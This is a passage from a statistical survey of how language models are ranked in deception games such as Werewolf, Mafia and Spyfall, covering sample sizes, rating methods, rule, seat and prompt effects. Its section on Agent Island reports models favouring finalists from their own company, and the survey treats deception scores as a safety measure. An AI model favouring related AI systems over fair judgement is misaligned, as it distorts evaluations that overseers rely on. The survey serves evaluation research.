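| Second to third place | 0.76 ± 0.68 points | 2 ± 11 points |

Elo separates first from second place more clearly than the equilibrium rating does, relative to each rating's margin of error. The equilibrium rating narrowly separates second from third, which Elo can't do, but this may be because it weights the roles differently rather than measuring skill more precisely.

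This meta-game also cannot detect cycles between models. Each payoff is the difference between two average win rates, so if A has a higher win rate than B as Seer, and B has a higher one than C, then A is also ahead of C. Averaging removes results specific to one pairing, such as A's wolves doing unusually well against B's village.

### How many games a meta-game needs

Tuyls and colleagues show how errors in the payoff table affect the equilibrium. If every measured payoff is within ε of its true value, no player can gain more than 2ε in the true game by deviating from an equilibrium of the measured game. The limit is 2ε because the measurements may overstate the current strategy's payoff by up to ε and understate an alternative's by up to ε. In a symmetric contest between two players, the limit is ε because a strategy always breaks even against itself.

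To keep all N payoffs within ε with probability 1 − δ, each one needs approximately

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

games. For eight models, or 28 pairs, with errors of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,400 games per pair and 39,000 in all. With 12 models and six games per pair, as Clocktower Bench may have had, the formula guarantees only that the win rates are within 81 points of the truth, which is no guarantee at all.

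The examples in Tuyls and colleagues' study show how many games the bound requires. Their AlphaGo data had between 63 and 133 games per pair for three versions of the program, which was enough to say with 78% confidence that every win rate was within 15 percentage points of its true value. In a simplified form of poker, where a player can win or lose up to 13 chips, they had 100 games for each combination of strategies but would have needed 886,000 to estimate payoffs to within 0.05 chips with 95% confidence.

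The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest variance the range of payoffs allows. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that this makes the bound loose when the real variance is much smaller. Win-or-lose games between similar models have nearly the maximum variance, so here the bound is only modestly loose. A bell-curve approximation would reduce the 1,400 games per pair to about 970. Bootstrapping is another option after the games are played. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that bootstrapped estimates of how much a player could gain by switching strategies are often accurate.

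Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, derive similar bounds for alpha-Rank. Under the strongest selection, the ranking depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, so it is exactly right if every such comparison is. If the smallest gap between any two payoffs is Δ and all payoffs lie between −M and M, the number of games for each match-up must exceed

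8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

where K is the number of players and S the number of match-ups. With eight models, two players, a smallest gap of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 6,800 games per pair, or 191,000 in total. If the smallest gap were 1 point, it would take 25 times as many.

The bound for weaker selection is too large to be useful. Even with eight match-ups, one of its factors exceeds 10^16. In simulations based on a ten-program soccer tournament and a three-player poker game, about 1,000 games per match-up gave reasonably accurate rankings.

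### Why near-ties are expensive

A small change in one win rate can drastically change an equilibrium. Suppose C beats A 50.1% of the time in the earlier example, instead of 55%. The three models still form a cycle, and Nash averaging rates them equal. The equilibrium gives A 71% of the weight and C 28%. If C's win rate drops to 49.9%, A beats both rivals and gets all the weight. B falls from a tie for first place to 10 points behind A, although none of B's results have changed.

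It would take about 2 million games between A and C to tell whether the true rate is above or below 50%. If the true rate were 55%, it would take 785 games.

The jump in the equilibrium hardly matters to someone choosing which model to field, because the old mix is still almost unbeatable after the change. An opponent who always fielded A would gain less than a tenth of a point. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this kind of stability holds in general, though they acknowledge that the equilibrium itself can jump. But a ranking is built from the equilibrium, so it jumps too. In games with several equilibria, small errors in the payoffs can also make the worst equilibrium look arbitrarily better or worse than it is, according to *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019).

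Rowland and colleagues tested methods that choose each match-up based on the results so far. With a limit of 100,000 games in the soccer simulation, some versions that required very high confidence used most of their games on a few close match-ups. This left too few games for the others, and these versions made more mistakes overall than when the required confidence was lower. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no such method is guaranteed to finish.

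### When an equilibrium rating is worth using

The case for equilibrium ratings is strongest when the pool contains many near-identical models or tests. Liu, Gemp and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, which casts doubt on its first place but not on the finding that the copies left its equilibrium rank unchanged.

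The protection depends on how the equilibrium is chosen. In the same experiment, ratings based on ordinary entropy changed when copies were added, so Liu, Gemp and colleagues designed a version of entropy that accounts for similarity between options. Game Arena's description specifies maximum entropy but doesn't mention this version. If Game Arena uses ordinary entropy and one model is best in every role, listing the four Villager seats as separate roles would raise their combined weight from 25% to 57%. Extra copies of a model would also change the mix of opponents and teammates in the games used to calculate every win rate in the table, which no choice of equilibrium can correct.

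Equilibrium ratings can also ignore most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight programs that had played 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put all its weight on four games and produced a four-way tie for first place, although one program, Rainbow, beat each of its rivals on a majority of the games. Adding scores for a human and a random player produced a different four-way tie, based on four games that included only one of the original four. On a set of eight tasks for language models, the method tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo by putting 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first.

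This is a serious drawback for a safety evaluation. An evaluator measuring how well a model deceives needs the Werewolf role to count, even if most models in the pool are equally good at it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes the choice of what counts away from the user. Separate deception and detection scores, with any weights stated in advance, are easier to interpret and keep their meaning when a new model joins the pool, provided that the reference opponents stay the same. An equilibrium rating is a useful addition when the pool has a well-measured cycle or many similar models, but few hidden-role rankings have enough games per pair to establish a cycle.

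## What happens to a ranking when games are removed from large tournaments

An analyst can check these calculations directly against a finished tournament by drawing a smaller sample of the recorded games, recomputing the ranking and seeing how much it changes. Repeating this many times shows roughly what rankings a smaller tournament with the same models and rules would have produced.

### Cycles that vanish as games accumulate

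Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues removed games from Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, which had 31,472. They counted one model as beating another head-to-head if it won more of the games in which the two were on opposing sides. The full data contain no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The team then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of 31,472 games each. These contained 47 cycles in total, an average of 0.047 per sample, so at least 953 samples had none. With samples of 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. Sampling noise created all of these cycles, since the original data contain none. An evaluator who ran 1,000 games and found two cycles would have little reason to think they were real.

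Noise can produce even more cycles in a round-robin between single-model teams, because each pair plays a separate match. Eight models form 56 trios. If all eight were equally good, each trio would have a 25% chance of forming a cycle, so an average of 14 would be cyclic, however many games each pair played.

The lack of cycles in the full data is also weaker evidence for a single ranking than it looks. If every game had seated each of the eight models exactly once, cycles would have been impossible whatever the models' skills, because one model's balance against another would be the difference between their total wins, and totals can't form a cycle. Cycles could appear in the samples only because line-ups varied, with some models filling several seats and others missing. Mixed tables therefore push the results toward a single order, even if A's wolves do unusually well against B's village.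 Game Arena's data support a single ranking for mixed tables, but cycles could still exist between teams made up of copies of a single model.

### Which places 31,472 games can settle

The same bootstrap samples show how secure each place is. The Ranked Pairs column gives the range of places that a model took in the middle 95% of samples:

| Model | Elo (95% interval) | Place under Ranked Pairs | Equilibrium rating, in points |
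| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 (144 to 160) | 1 | 0.10 ± 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 (116 to 132) | 2–3 | −0.36 ± 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 (115 to 130) | 2–4 | −1.12 ± 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (103 to 119) | 3–4 | −1.31 ± 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 (89 to 105) | 5 | −3.67 ± 0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 (43 to 59) | 6–7 | −5.23 ± 0.82 |
| Grok 4 | 39 (33 to 48) | 6–7 | −5.28 ± 0.89 |
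| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 8 | −6.78 ± 1.15 |

First, fifth and last place are secure. The three models in between first and fifth can change places, as can the two Groks.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 remain practically tied on Elo even after all 31,472 games. The ±11-point margin on their gap is probably too wide, because it treats their errors as independent. The analysts fixed GPT-5 mini at zero, so every interval in the Elo column is a margin of error on the gap to GPT-5 mini. If the schedule was roughly even, the gap between any other two models has about the same margin, ±8 points. With that margin, Flash and GPT-5.2 are the only pair that Elo can't separate. Confirming a true gap of 2 points with 80% power would take about a million games on this schedule.

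With 1,000 games, the margin of error on each gap between ratings would grow to about ±45 points. The top four models span only 41 points, so we could not confirm the order of any two of them from their Elo ratings. This helps explain why cycles are so common in samples of that size.

Game Arena's chess tournament separated about the same share of its pairs as Werewolf did, with one-fourteenth as many games. Eleven models played 40 games per pair, or 2,200 in total, and 47 of the 55 pairs have Elo intervals that don't overlap, compared with 23 of 28 in Werewolf. The chess ratings span 1,325 points, nearly nine times the Werewolf range. Some of that difference may come from the models' skills, but a chess player also has no teammates to dilute its effect on the result.

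### Do narrower intervals mean more information?

Group Elo, OpenSkill and the equilibrium rating rank the eight models in the same order, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium rating has narrower intervals and distinguishes better between the models.

The methods use different units, so the widths of their intervals don't establish this. It is fairer to compare the widths relative to the distance between the first and last models. For the Elo ratings in the table above, which come from the head-to-head results, the margin is about 5% of that distance for every model except the one fixed at zero. For the equilibrium rating, it is 2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 5% for Gemini 3 Flash, and between 9% and 17% for the other six. By this measure, the equilibrium intervals are narrower than Elo's only for the top two models.

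Much of this pattern depends on which model the ratings are measured against. The equilibrium rating probably compares models mainly with Gemini 3 Pro, so its intervals are narrowest at the top of the ranking. Fixing Gemini 3 Pro's Elo at zero, instead of GPT-5 mini's, would reduce Gemini 3 Pro's Elo interval to zero width without adding any information about which model is better.

Counting separated pairs avoids the problem of units, although the count still depends somewhat on the reference point. The equilibrium intervals separate 22 pairs, one fewer than the Elo intervals. They separate Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Elo intervals don't, but they don't separate either Grok model from GPT-5 mini.

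Claude Sonnet trails Claude Opus by 9% of the full range on Elo and by 34% on the equilibrium rating, probably because the equilibrium rating gives much more weight to Sonnet's weakness in the Seer role. The larger gap therefore doesn't mean that the equilibrium rating extracts more information from the games.

Group Elo and OpenSkill may also have wide intervals because of how the software updated the ratings. If it used a fixed step size after each game, resampling would add noise by changing which games came last. The Elo ratings in the table don't have this problem because they were fitted to head-to-head results.

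A better way to compare the methods would be to divide the games into two random halves, rank the models separately on each half with each method, and check which method's two rankings agree more often. A method that makes better use of the games should give more consistent rankings, whatever units it scores in.

### When games of one kind stand in for a whole tournament

*SocialGym* compared the rankings from random halves of its tournament data. The tournament has ten models and 18 competitive games, including Rock-Paper-Scissors and six hidden-role games such as Werewolves and Spyfall. In the hidden-role games, a single model plays each side, and each pair of models plays six times per game. The correlation between halves was 0.89 to 0.94 for the hidden-role, bluffing and simple matrix games, 0.68 for economic games, and 0.55 for games of alliance and persuasion. The last two groups contain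 only two competitive games each.

The full tournament of 3,778 games separates 38 of the 45 pairs of models. The 1,620 hidden-role games alone separate 35, all in the same order as the full tournament. When unseparated pairs are included, the two rankings put 42 of the 45 in the same order. Removing all the other games, more than half the total, would therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged.

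The hidden-role ranking agrees with the full ranking partly because hidden-role games make up a large share of the full ranking. An average that gives each of the five groups of games equal weight still correlates at 0.96 with the full ranking, but it includes the hidden-role games, whose ratings are the most spread out. An average of only the other four groups correlates at about 0.65 with the hidden-role ranking. The first two models stay the same, but Gemma3-4B rises from eighth to third and Gemma3-12B falls from fifth to ninth.

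Other kinds of game sometimes separate models clearly but in a different order. The bluffing games, such as Liar's Dice, separate 27 pairs of models, six of them in the opposite order from the full ranking. Playing more bluffing games would make that disagreement more certain, so an evaluator who wants to measure deception in hidden-role games can't replace them with cheaper bluffing games.

The published intervals are also too narrow. A six-player game of Werewolves with two wolves is recorded as eight identical results, one for each pair of opposing players. Across the six hidden-role games, the average is 5.5 results per game played. The bootstrap in *SocialGym* resamples these results individually instead of by whole game, which gives a margin of about ±15 Elo points for the hidden-role ratings. Sampling theory predicts about ±34 for evenly matched models if each game counts once.

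Correcting for this would make the hidden-role intervals about two and a half times as wide, but roughly 30 of the 35 separated pairs would stay separated. The large gap between the top six models and the bottom four would remain. GPT-4o's lead over the models just below it would become less certain, and so would which model ranks last.

### Ten versions of Spyfall

In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location. The players question each other, and the spy tries to work out the location before the others identify the spy. *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) had six models play this game in English, Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. In each game, one model was the spy and four copies of another model were the remaining players. Some versions used ordinary locations, and others used local places or foods. Each pair of models played 60 games in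 each of the ten scenarios, for a total of 9,000 games.

The ratings had a margin of about ±35 Elo points within a scenario and ±11 over all ten. The margin shrank by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, as expected with ten times as many games. Both margins are also close to the ±33 and ±10 that sampling theory predicts for evenly matched models. The bootstrap here redraws whole matches, so it avoids the problem in *SocialGym*.

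Over all 9,000 games, the third-placed model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, is 13 points ahead of Gemma3-12B, but Gemma is ahead in four of the ten scenarios. Those four reversals are little evidence that Gemma is better in some languages and Qwen in others, because sampling error would produce about three even if Qwen were 13 points better in every scenario. The overall order is also uncertain, since Qwen ranked higher in 93% of the bootstrap samples, short of the 97.5% needed for significance.

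Qwen won just under 47% of its 600 games against Gemma despite its higher rating, and Wibowo and colleagues describe the match-up as unfavourable to Qwen. This finding is also uncertain, because the win rate has a margin of error of ±4 points and the two models could plausibly be evenly matched.

Wibowo and colleagues also tested the bootstrap against games that were actually repeated. They took 598 games from the Egyptian foods scenario, the hardest for spies, and ran each three times with the same match-up. The same side won all three times in 62% of the match-ups, compared with the 25% expected from fair coin flips. The line-up therefore made a difference, but the result of one game was still a poor predictor of the next.

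On average, a model's rating varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25 Elo points. The bootstrap intervals for that scenario, adjusted for the smaller number of games, predict almost the same figure. First place also changed between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points in the first, trailed by 90 in the second and led by 30 in the third. Over all ten scenarios, Pro's lead of 29 points is statistically significant.

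### How many repetitions strategic games need

A study of simpler games shows how much the required number of matches depends on the game. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on five two-player games with no conversation or hidden roles. They ran each match-up 300 times, then drew smaller samples and checked how often each pair of models ranked in the same order as in the full data.

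In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 runs per match-up were enough for 95% of the orderings to agree with the full data. Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several battlefields, needed 200, which was the smallest number that reached 95% in all five games. Ten models form 45 match-ups, so 200 runs of each would take 9,000 games of Colonel Blotto.

The number of games needed to rank models depends on how far apart their average scores are, as well as on how much individual scores vary. Relative to their average, individual scores varied least in Colonel Blotto and most in Cournot Duopoly. But in Colonel Blotto nearly all the models divided their budgets evenly, and their average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100, compared with 7.8 to 48.9 in Cournot Duopoly. The required number of games can therefore rise sharply if all the models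 learn to play alike.

Even 200 runs may be too few, because the study compares each sample with the full 300 runs, which include that sample. If two models are equally good, their order in the full data is due to chance, but 200 runs drawn without repeats would still match that order about 80% of the time. At 300 runs, the match would be 100% by definition. Agreement with the full data therefore doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

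Mammadli and colleagues also calculated the share of pairs of models whose difference was large enough to detect with 80% power. This calculation doesn't require comparison with a final ranking. The share stopped rising at around 150 runs per match-up, and in some games it was too low to be useful even with all 300.

### What replaying the same games leaves out

The repeated Spyfall games show that the bootstrap can accurately predict the noise from replaying the same match-ups. But every bootstrap sample has the same prompts, rules and opponents as the original tournament, so any bias they introduce stays in the ranking.

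About 19% of the 9,000 Spyfall games ended because a model failed to answer in the required format, and Llama 3.1 8B caused 71% of those failures. Its last place is statistically secure but partly reflects these formatting errors, which would recur every time the games were resampled. A clearer prompt or more tolerant software might raise its rating by more than the published margin of error.

Resampling games also cannot show how a change in the rules would affect the results. For example, Game Arena's rule adjustments lowered the village's win rate by 17 points in games between copies of one model.

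The limit from opponents can be calculated. Mammadli and colleagues use Miller's formula for test questions, with opponents in place of questions. If two models each play K games against the same M opponents, the smallest difference between them that is detectable with 80% power is

d = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/M)

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the two models changes from one opponent to another. Playing more games per opponent shrinks the two σ² terms, which represent luck, but does not change ω².

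Suppose two models play the same eight opponents, and the gap between their win rates varies across opponents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 150 games against each opponent, the smallest detectable difference is about 11.4 points. Doubling the number of games lowers it to 10.7, and unlimited games would lower it only to 9.9. With 32 opponents, unlimited games would lower it to about 5 points.

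This limit applies only to claims about opponents in general. A bootstrap that resamples only games omits ω², so its intervals can become very narrow even though the result against a ninth opponent remains uncertain.

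## Experiments on roles, seats, names and prompts

To find out how other rules, seats or prompts would affect a ranking, researchers have to run new games with them. Only a few have done so, but some of the effects they found are larger than the gaps between leading models.

### Four versions of the Werewolf rules

In pilot games of eight-player Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that the village had an easy routine for winning. The Seer announces itself at once and the Doctor protects it every night, so the Werewolves can't kill the player who keeps exposing them. The team then changed the rules in three steps and played 500 games of each version, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in every seat:

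| Version | Changes from the version above | Village win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | – | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | The Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Fixed order | Speaking and voting order stay the same; a tied vote eliminates nobody | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Balanced | The order rotates; the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights in a row | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Together, the changes lowered the village's win rate by 17 points, with a margin of error of ±6. It is less clear which change caused the drop. Stopping the Doctor from protecting itself made no detectable difference. The ban on protecting the same player twice in a row directly targets the Seer-and-Doctor routine, but it came in the last step, where the win rate fell by only 4 ± 6 points. The one clear drop between neighbouring versions, 12 ± 6 points, came when the team changed the speaking order,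 the voting order and the tie rule at the same time.

The tie rule is the most likely cause. Under the standard rules, a tied vote exiles one of the tied players at random. Without that exile, a tie uses up one of the village's three exile votes, and the village must exile a Werewolf in both of the others. About 270 games of each version would be enough to confirm a 12-point effect from the tie rule alone.

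### What theory predicts for the base rate

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) calculates how often each side would win with perfect play and no Seer or detective. In the citizens' best strategy, which ignores the discussion, all the players announce a random number at the same moment, the sum picks one player, and everybody votes for that player. No other strategy would do better, because the mafia could follow it too, posing as citizens until they had a majority. Each vote therefore removes a random player, and each side's chance of winning depends only on how many mafia and citizens there are.

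Let V(n, m) be the village's chance of winning when a day begins with n players, m of them mafia. Each day removes one player by vote and each night removes one citizen, so

V(n, m) = (m/n) × V(n − 2, m − 1) + (1 − m/n) × V(n − 2, m)

V, the village's chance of winning, is 1 when no Werewolves are left and 0 once they make up half the table. If eight players start with a night kill and the village eliminates players at random, it would win 54% of games against one Werewolf, 23% against two and 6% against three. Against two Werewolves, the table would need 22 players for the village to win half its games.

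Braverman and colleagues prove that in large games, the sides are evenly matched when the size of the mafia is on the order of the square root of the number of players. Doubling the mafia therefore requires about four times as many players to keep the game fair. They also conjectured a more general rule, which *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves. If the informed group acts in every round and the uninformed group acts in a share α of them, a fair game with R players has a mafia of about R^α. Citizens act in half the rounds, so α is 1/2, which gives the square root.

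Braverman and colleagues show that adding a single detective makes the fair size of the mafia a fixed fraction of the players. Their results with detectives only put limits on each side's chances of winning, but Brand (2026) found provably optimal play for one detective against one mafioso in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*. The detective uses cryptography to send the town an anonymous list of players in random order. The town exiles players from the top of the list, revealing one name at a time, while the detective investigates from the bottom. In a five-player game that starts by day, these strategies give the town an 83% chance of winning, compared with 47% if it exiles players at random.

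A role's base rate depends on how well the players use their information as well as on the rules. In eight-player Werewolf, the village would win 23% of games if players were exiled at random, but it won 57% to 73% when Gemini 3 Pro Preview played both sides. A weaker model might share the Seer's findings less effectively, so the base rate from Gemini's games may not apply to it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the figures vary with the model and use them mainly to compare rules.

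Secret Mafia, the six-player game in *MINDGAMES*, should favour the mafia heavily. It has two mafiosos and starts at night, so the village gets only two exile votes and must exile a mafioso in each. If exiles were random, the village would win 13% of the time. *MINDGAMES* compares each agent's win rate in a role with that agent's average over all roles. Agents consistently won more often than their own average as mafia, and tended to win less often as villager, Doctor or Detective.

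One team's agent at first won only 16% of its games as a villager, little better than if exiles were chosen at random. Improvements to its design raised this to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Invalid moves may have added to the mafia's advantage, since many came from Doctors and Detectives, roles that only the village has.

### How much the luck of the draw matters

When a model draws its role at random, part of the luck in its result comes from the draw. If q is the chance of joining the informed minority, w the win rate there and u the win rate on the other side, the draw contributes a variance of

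q(1 − q)(w − u)²

Under the standard Werewolf rules, a player has a 1/4 chance of being a werewolf. The werewolves win 26.6% of games and the villagers win 73.4%, so the random draw of roles contributes 0.041 to the variance of a player's result. A player in a random seat wins 61.7% of the time, which gives a total variance of 0.236. The role draw accounts for 17% of that total.

| Game | Informed side's win rate | Chance of joining it | Share of variance due to the role |
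| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Werewolf, standard rules | 26.6% | 1/4 | 17% |
| Werewolf, balanced rules | 43.3% | 1/4 | 1% |
| Mini-Mafia, the three players who talk | 35.4% | 1/3 | 8% |
| Secret Mafia, if exiles were random | 86.7% | 1/3 | 51% |

Removing the luck of the deal entirely would save an evaluator only about one game in six under the standard rules and almost none under the balanced rules. Most of the luck comes from what happens after the deal. The deal would matter much more in Secret Mafia, where it could account for half the variance in a single result.

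Playing more games doesn't reduce the bias from an uneven schedule. Under the standard rules, an average model that is a Werewolf in half its games instead of a quarter would win 50% of the time instead of 62%. After about 70 games, the 95% interval around its win rate would be more likely than not to exclude 62%. Under the balanced rules, the error is 3 points, so this would take about 860 games.

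Missing records can also make role shares uneven. The dataset from the MindGames competition leaves out players who died before they acted. The 882 games of the final stage had 5,292 seats, but the dataset contains only 4,716 records. If all the missing players were on the village side, that side makes up 63% of the records instead of 67%. Because the mafia wins more often, averaging the records would slightly overstate the agents' win rates. The error would be largest for any agent that the mafia tended to kill first.

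### The last word

Costa and Vicente randomized the speaking order in their 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia, so they could measure its effect. The town did best when the detective spoke last:

| Last speaker | Town's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Detective | 71.7% |
| Villager | 63.6% |
| Mafioso | 58.6% |

The town's win rate was 13 points higher when the detective spoke last than when the mafioso did, with a margin of error of about ±2. Costa and Vicente report that detectives gained 7.10 points from speaking last and mafiosos gained 6.04. Their baseline is all games, including those in which the player spoke last. Compared only with the games in which someone else spoke last, the gains are 10.7 and 9.1 points.

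Both are larger than the differences between the best models. The table below pools each model's 500 games against the five reference models:

| Difference in win rate, in points | As detective | As mafioso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaking last or not | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| First and second model | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| First and fifth model | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| First and last model | 51.4 | 20.2 |

If the fifth-best detective always spoke last and the best never did, the fifth-best would rank higher. When the order is random, speaking position does not bias the ranking and accounts for only about 1% of the variance in a detective's results.

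The advantage of speaking last makes sense in Mini-Mafia, where two players contradict each other in front of one undecided listener and nobody can answer the final speech. It doesn't carry over to every game. In Fu's much larger study of a word game, impostors did about 1 point worse when they spoke in the middle or at the end. Yet *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that older models tended to vote against early speakers in a similar game. An evaluator therefore can't use the effect measured in one game to correct results from another. Game Arena's rules rotate the first speaker, but its experiment doesn't show how much this matters because it never varied speaking order independently of other changes.

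### Names and labels

A player's name has a smaller effect. Across all roles in Mini-Mafia, players called Bob won 55.96% of their games, Alice 55.55%, Charlie 54.16% and Diana 53.76%. Costa and Vicente report a gap of 2.20 points between Bob and Diana, with a standard error of 0.68.

That standard error is slightly too small because it treats the two names' results as independent. Both were among the three surviving players in about half the games, and in two-thirds of those they were on opposite sides, so a win for one was a loss for the other. Allowing for this raises the standard error to about 0.76. Bob and Diana have the largest gap of the six possible pairs, but it remains significant after correcting for that (p = 0.02), so the name effect is probably real.

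The evidence for a gender effect is much weaker. Costa and Vicente describe a mild bias in favour of male names, which won 55.06% of the time against 54.66% for female names, but this difference is smaller than its standard error.

Confirming a 2.2-point difference between two names with 80% power takes about 8,100 games per name. Few evaluators could detect such an effect in their own tournament. But the gap between the names Bob and Diana is larger than the gap between the two best detectives, so the effect would still distort a close ranking if each model always played under the same name.

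Numbered labels can have a similar effect. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model without extra training clearly preferred to kill Player 0 when it played as a Werewolf. If a Seer always sat in that seat, the village would lose its best source of information on the first night unusually often. The word-game study also found that the order of candidates in the prompt influenced the vote.

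### Models from the same company

The best evidence on how models treat related models comes from *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a game without hidden roles based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play five rounds. In each round, they talk privately in pairs, argue publicly for their own survival and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain.

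Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and looked at finals between models from different companies. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The analysis accounts for some companies' finalists being more popular overall and groups the votes by game.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own models, in points | p-value |
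| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15.7 | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 | 0.13 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 0.18 |

Only OpenAI's figure is statistically significant on its own, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google's 95% interval is roughly −3 to 24 points, so Google's models could favour each other more than OpenAI's do, or not at all.

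The players had anonymous names, so a juror couldn't tell from a finalist's name which company had made it. The juror may have recognized a familiar style, as players in Werewolf Arena seemed to do. Or models with similar training may find similar speeches convincing, in which case a juror could favour a related model without recognizing it.

Either explanation is a problem for ratings. Murphy's rating system assumes each model has a fixed skill regardless of the other players, and Murphy warns that the voting results cast doubt on this. In an evenly balanced final, a single juror decides the result 37.5% of the time, so one juror with an 8.3-point preference raises its favourite's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, so its finalists had more potential allies than those of a company with one or two.

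In a hidden-role game, a villager that trusted models from its own company could raise their deception scores and lower its own detection score. No study has yet measured this effect in Werewolf. Game Arena's ranking is partly protected because its eight models include two from each of four companies. This spreads any advantage evenly if every company's models favour each other to the same degree, but Murphy's estimates leave that uncertain.

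### Changing the prompt

Every Mini-Mafia result above comes from one prompt of about 800 words, which explains the rules, the roles and the format for answers. Costa and Vicente also tested a 12-word version that gives little more than the names of the player and the other players, followed by the player's memory of the game. The ten models' deception scores under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.5 ± 0.2.

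A third version kept the short prompt but extended the discussion from two rounds to eight. Its scores also correlated at 0.5 with the original scores, and at 0.6 with the scores from the short prompt and two rounds. Lengthening the discussion therefore seems to have changed the scores about as much as shortening the prompt did. In pilot runs, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, did not significantly change win rates.

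Costa and Vicente call the rankings highly consistent across these conditions in one caption, but describe the agreement as moderate in the accompanying text. "Moderate" fits a correlation of 0.5 better. With only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The 12-word prompt is an extreme case, and Costa and Vicente treat the result as an upper limit on how much the prompt matters.

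Luck alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement between prompt versions. In the main experiment, the models' win rates as mafioso had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and luck accounted for about 8% of the variance. If the other versions used as many games, luck alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.92. On that assumption, a correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance comes from skill that carries over between prompts, 8% from luck, and the remaining 42% from the prompt's effect on each model. The prompt would then typically shift a model's win rate by about 4.5 points and the gap between two models by about 6.4 points.

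The formula that Mammadli and colleagues use for opponents also works for prompts. If two models each play G games under each of P prompts, and the true gap between them varies from prompt to prompt with variance τ², then

variance of the measured gap = τ²/P + 0.5/(P × G)

P × G is the number of games per model. As with opponents, more games shrink only the second term, which represents luck, and only more prompts can shrink the first. With τ at 6.4 points, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models would be:

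| Prompts | 100 games per model | 1,000 games per model | 10,000 games per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±19 points | ±13 points | ±13 points |
| 5 | ±15 points | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 20 | ±14 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |

With a single prompt, increasing the number of games from 1,000 to 10,000 adds almost no precision. Spreading 1,000 games over 20 prompts gives a far more precise result than playing 10,000 games with one prompt. With only 100 games per model, luck is the main source of error, so extra prompts help much less.

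The two sources of error are equal at 0.5/τ² games per prompt, which is about 120 games here. Ordinary rewording of a prompt would probably change the results less than cutting it from 800 words to 12. If τ were 2 points, the errors would be equal at 1,250 games per prompt, and a single prompt would be enough for most published rankings.

The formula assumes that both models play under the same prompts, so any effect that makes lying equally easier for both cancels out. It also assumes that the prompts vary as much as those the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Twenty light edits of the same text would make τ look small without showing the effect of different instructions. If the claim concerns only one prompt, such as a competition's official prompt, the τ² term disappears and the evaluator can use that prompt for every game.

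## Designs that need fewer games

Spreading the same number of games over several prompts can make a result more precise. People who test chess and poker programs have found other ways to learn more from each game, but not all of them work for games of conversation.

### Mirrored games

In a pair of mirrored games, two models play the same deal twice and swap sides after the first game. If the deal favours one side, each model benefits once.

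The saving depends on how much the deal matters. A random seed is a number that fixes the deal and any later cards or dice. Suppose two equally good models play from a seed that gives the first side a probability p of winning. A model wins its first game with probability p and its second with probability 1 − p, so it expects one win from the pair whatever the seed. With the seed fixed, the two games are independent and each has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaged over seeds, the variance per game is

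E[p(1 − p)] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p)

where μ is the average of p. Games with separate seeds have a variance of μ(1 − μ), so mirroring removes Var(p), the part due to the seed. If every seed gives the first side the same chance, mirroring saves nothing. If the seed alone decides the winner, every pair ends with one win each and no luck remains.

When the models differ in strength, the covariance between their chances of winning from the same side replaces Var(p). Mirroring achieves little unless a deal that helps one model's Werewolves also helps the other's.

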